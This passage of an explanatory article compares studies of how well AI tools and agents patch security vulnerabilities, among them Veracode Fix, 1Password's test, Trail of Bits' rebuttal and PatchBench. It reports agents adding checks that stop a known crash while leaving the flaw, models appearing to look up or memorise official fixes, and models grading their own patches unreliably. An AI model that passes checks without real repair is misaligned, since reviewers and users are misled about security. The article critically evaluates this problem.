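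It's also unclear what the minutes measure. The interviewee described the 150 and 12 minutes as the time developers took to find vulnerabilities, and Forrester uses them to claim a 92% cut in detection time. Elsewhere, Forrester labels the same figures as the time to fix a flaw. The interviewee also said scanning the application took most of the 12 minutes.

A more interesting claim is that developers used to fix about 5% of defects and now fix about 80%. That would be a large improvement even if the timings were wrong. The 80% figure is higher than the 74% of Java findings for which Veracode said Fix could offer a patch, so developers may have fixed some flaws by hand, or the insurer's flaws may be unusual. Forrester doesn't report how many of the patches were correct. About 60% of developers in the trial accepted at least part of a suggestion, compared with under 20% for competing tools.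 This shows that they preferred the tool, but it doesn't show that the patches worked.

### A rival's test of a similar tool

In early 2024, Berabi, Gronskiy and colleagues wrote in *DeepCode AI Fix* about security companies' AI repair tools in general. They said that outside marketing materials there was "little understanding of the underlying accuracy of the provided fixes." Several of them worked for Snyk, which sells a scanner that competes with Veracode's, and the paper introduced their own repair tool.

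Their tool resembles Fix in that a scanner finds the flaw and a language model receives only a small piece of the code. To choose that piece, the tool keeps deleting code from the file as long as the scanner still reports the flaw. The model repairs what remains, and the tool merges the change back into the original file. This would help with the earlier example in which one method builds a database command and another runs it. If the scanner needs both methods to detect the injection, both stay in the snippet.

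In a study by Berabi and colleagues, the best version of their system removed more than 80% of the reported defects in JavaScript programs, and its patch exactly matched the human one in 10% to 50% of cases. The true success rate probably lies between these figures. A patch can remove a warning but break the program, as deleting any statement would in one of the study's examples, and a correct patch can differ from the human one. Only 40 of the scanner's 156 rules concerned security, so the test also included many ordinary bugs.

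### When the model has to devise the repair

In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) tested AI-written patches by attacking the repaired programs. The study used 64 real vulnerabilities in Java projects, each with an exploit that works on the flawed program and fails on a properly repaired one. Al-Maamari gave a Gemini model the code and the flaw's name and CWE number, and asked for a corrected version. The model wrote five patches for each flaw, or 320 in total, and one was excluded because of a timeout, leaving 319.

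Al-Maamari calls the model Gemini 2.0 Flash in the introduction but Gemini 3 Flash in the experiment description, the limitations and the reference list. The newer model seems more likely. Either way, it is one of Google's faster models, and it had only one attempt at each patch, with no chance to run the code and correct itself.

Only 79 patches (24.8%) compiled, stopped the exploit and passed the project's tests. Another 42 didn't compile, and 164 failed both the exploit test and the project's tests. One stopped the exploit but broke something else. The remaining 33 (10.3%) passed the project's tests but left the program exploitable. A team that relied only on the project's tests would have accepted 112 patches, 29% of which left the program exploitable.

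The main cause of failure was a wrong repair strategy, the problem a reference patch should help with most. Al-Maamari's prompt included no sample solution to copy, which makes it close to the design Veracode says it rejected. Al-Maamari suggests testing whether standard repair patterns for each flaw type would reduce these errors.

But Al-Maamari also argues that success is "all-or-nothing", so better prompts or examples probably won't fix failed patches. The study doesn't support this. Most patches that compiled scored close to 1 or 0.5, but half of the score came from an exploit test that a patch could only pass or fail. A patch that nearly fixed the flaw would get the same security score as one that did nothing. The experiment also used only one prompt, without examples.

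The results by flaw type are also uncertain. The model fixed infinite loops 45% of the time, cross-site scripting 17% of the time, and faulty input validation never. But the cross-site scripting figure comes from only 30 patches for about six vulnerabilities.

### The dispute over 1Password's test

The password-manager company 1Password ran a much larger test on harder flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six serious vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome and the Linux kernel. Developers had disclosed them so recently that the fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each official fix had changed several files, functions or code paths.

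1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 6,480 patch attempts. The researchers excluded 400 in which the model appeared to look up the official fix. Of the remaining 6,080, 26.0% closed the vulnerability without causing other problems. Another 20.1% closed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one or did both.

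1Password deliberately gave the models wrong information in some runs, so the averages depend on the mix of prompts. The runs with correct guidance are the closest parallel to Veracode Fix. The table combines 1Password's own figures with two from the revised paper, as reported by 山下 (2026) in *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, a Japanese news article.

| What the model received | Clean fixes |
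|---|---|
| No guidance on how to fix the flaw | 24.7% |
| Known-correct information and guidance | 31% |
| Wrong information about the cause or the fix | 15% |
| A plausible but wrong suggested fix | 7.4% |

Correct guidance raised the success rate by about six percentage points, while a wrong suggestion lowered it by about 17. If that pattern holds for simpler flaws, picking the wrong reference patch could be worse than using none.

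The size of the benefit is uncertain. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes the paper's fix rate with correct guidance as 65.0%, more than double the 31% that 1Password gives. A looser definition of "fix" probably doesn't explain the gap, because both sources give about 15% for wrong guidance. At 65%, the case for giving a model the solution would look much stronger.

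The grading was also unreliable. The two models graded their own patches and each other's, and flyingpenguin reports that their grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, 248 patches contained a particular error, and the AI graders caught it in 24. Linux's maintainers had made the same error in their first fix. The paper doesn't give a success rate for people, so readers can't tell whether 26% is worse than a rushed programmer would do.

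In September 2026, Naik of the security company Trail of Bits published a reply calling the test misleading. According to Wheeler, Naik objected that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test, and that 1Password used only the default reasoning settings. Naik found that 86% of patches (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the exploit the researchers had supplied, but acknowledged that this figure greatly overstated how many patches fully fixed the flaws.

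The objection to wrong instructions is fair if someone quotes 26% as the general success rate of AI patches. It doesn't apply to the 31%, because those runs used correct information. The limits on testing and reasoning may have lowered that figure too, and 1Password has since conceded that its constraints may have reduced the models' success.

Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on a project to repair open-source software (Trail of Bits, *Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026). It has a stake in the argument because 1Password's paper criticizes two of the project's patches. Hussain's *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026) lists further faults in 1Password's paper, including arithmetic errors and the omission of earlier research. Hussain and all three 1Password authors used to work for Trail of Bits.

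### Why blocking one exploit isn't enough

In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between blocking an exploit and repairing a flaw. They tested AI agents, which can read a whole project, run commands and revise their work. OpenAI's Codex agent passed 97.3% of the tasks on an older set of public vulnerabilities, but the researchers distrusted this score for two reasons. About a quarter of the patches from three agents closely resembled the developers' original fixes, which suggests that the models had memorized them. The test also checked only whether one known input still crashed the program.

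A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, illustrates the second problem. The compiler was supposed to pack a long list of arguments into an array, but it miscounted and sometimes didn't. A later part of the program expected an array and crashed. The developers corrected the count. The AI agent instead added a check where the program crashed, which stopped the reported crash but left the wrong count in the compiler. A similar command could still trigger the flaw by another route.

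For their own benchmark, Shen and colleagues moved old C and C++ vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same projects and rewrote the surrounding code so that a memorized patch would no longer fit. They kept only flaws whose proper fix lay outside the functions named in the crash report, which left 213 tasks from 32 projects. They then attacked each patched program with variants of the original exploit, ran the project's tests and checked that harmless inputs still produced the right output.

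| Agent and model | Blocked the original exploit | Blocked its variants too | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Buttercup with GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Across all 11 agents, 83.1% of patches blocked the original exploit but only 45.3% passed every check, so testing with that exploit alone overstated success by a factor of 1.83. If the same ratio applied to Naik's 86%, about 47% of the patches in that test would be correct. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different flaws, but it suggests that the true rate may be well above 1Password's 26% and well below 86%.

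Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task only increased the share that Codex solved from 59.2% to 61.5%. Even among the Codex patches that passed the full set of checks, the researchers found that 7.1% left part of the underlying flaw in place.

Better models did help. With the same OpenHands software, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16 percentage points more of the tasks than GPT-5. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so the best agents now probably score above 59%, though it is hard to guess how far above.

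### What carries over to Veracode Fix

None of these studies tested Fix, and their failure rates probably overstate how often it fails. The agents in PatchBench started from a crash and had to find the cause, often in a distant part of the program. Fix starts from the line and data path that a scanner has already identified. It doesn't support C or C++, and it concentrates on common flaws with standard solutions. Most importantly, it doesn't rely on the model to devise a repair strategy, the step that usually went wrong in the Java study.

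The advantage should vary by flaw. Tim Jarrett, Veracode's vice president of product, similarly says in CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* that SQL injection is easy to patch automatically, but cross-site scripting may need more context or a person's help because attackers can exploit it in several ways. He also thinks it is "premature" to let an AI agent merge its own patches without review.

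The kinds of failure found in these studies apply to Fix better than the failure rates do. Fix could still put a standard solution in the wrong place, or block one route to a flaw and miss another. Its users could still assume a flaw is fixed because the code passes a test.

PatchBench also gives a reason to doubt Wysopal's preference for specialized tools. Buttercup, which Trail of Bits built for an automated repair competition, did worse than the general-purpose agents when both used GPT-5.6 Sol. So did RoboDuck, another competition system, which scored 29.6%. A third system, Atlantis, includes a component that can change only one function per patch. Shen and colleagues think such restrictions helped older models that planned poorly but hinder newer ones. Fix's small snippets and fixed templates may be starting to hinder newer models too. But the comparison is limited, because a template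 contains knowledge about the right solution and a restriction on the number of functions does not.

A fair test of Fix would apply its first-choice patches to a random sample of real findings, then attack each repaired program in several ways and run the ordinary tests. It would also count the findings for which Fix offers no patch, and run the same model without the reference patches to measure how much those patches contribute.

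### After the patch is written

A correct patch protects users only after someone accepts it. In the first week of its project with OpenAI, Trail of Bits found hundreds of bugs in open-source software. It filed 64 pull requests and 51 issues across 19 projects, with many more still in coordinated disclosure. The projects' maintainers, whom Trail of Bits describes as already stretched, have to separate real vulnerabilities from plausible false alarms.

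Large companies have trouble keeping up too. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model so they can find and fix flaws in their software. In April 2026, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint, according to a ProPublica investigation republished in Techdirt's *bug patching* archive. A Microsoft manager described the effort to catch up as "a mad dash". In May, Anthropic said that progress now depends on "how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch", according to 1Password.

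Veracode's customers have an easier job than people who send patches to open-source projects, because they scan their own code and don't need outside maintainers to accept a patch, but they still have to review it. Wheeler quotes the 1Password researchers as saying that judging a patch for a complex flaw often takes at least as much understanding as writing one. If so, automation saves experts little or no time on those flaws, and bad patches add to their work.

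Suppose a reviewer has five hours a week and spends ten minutes on each patch, and so can review 30 patches a week. If 59% of the patches are correct and the reviewer catches every bad one, the team gets about 18 repairs a week. If 26% are correct, the team gets about 8, and the reviewer spends most of the five hours rejecting code.
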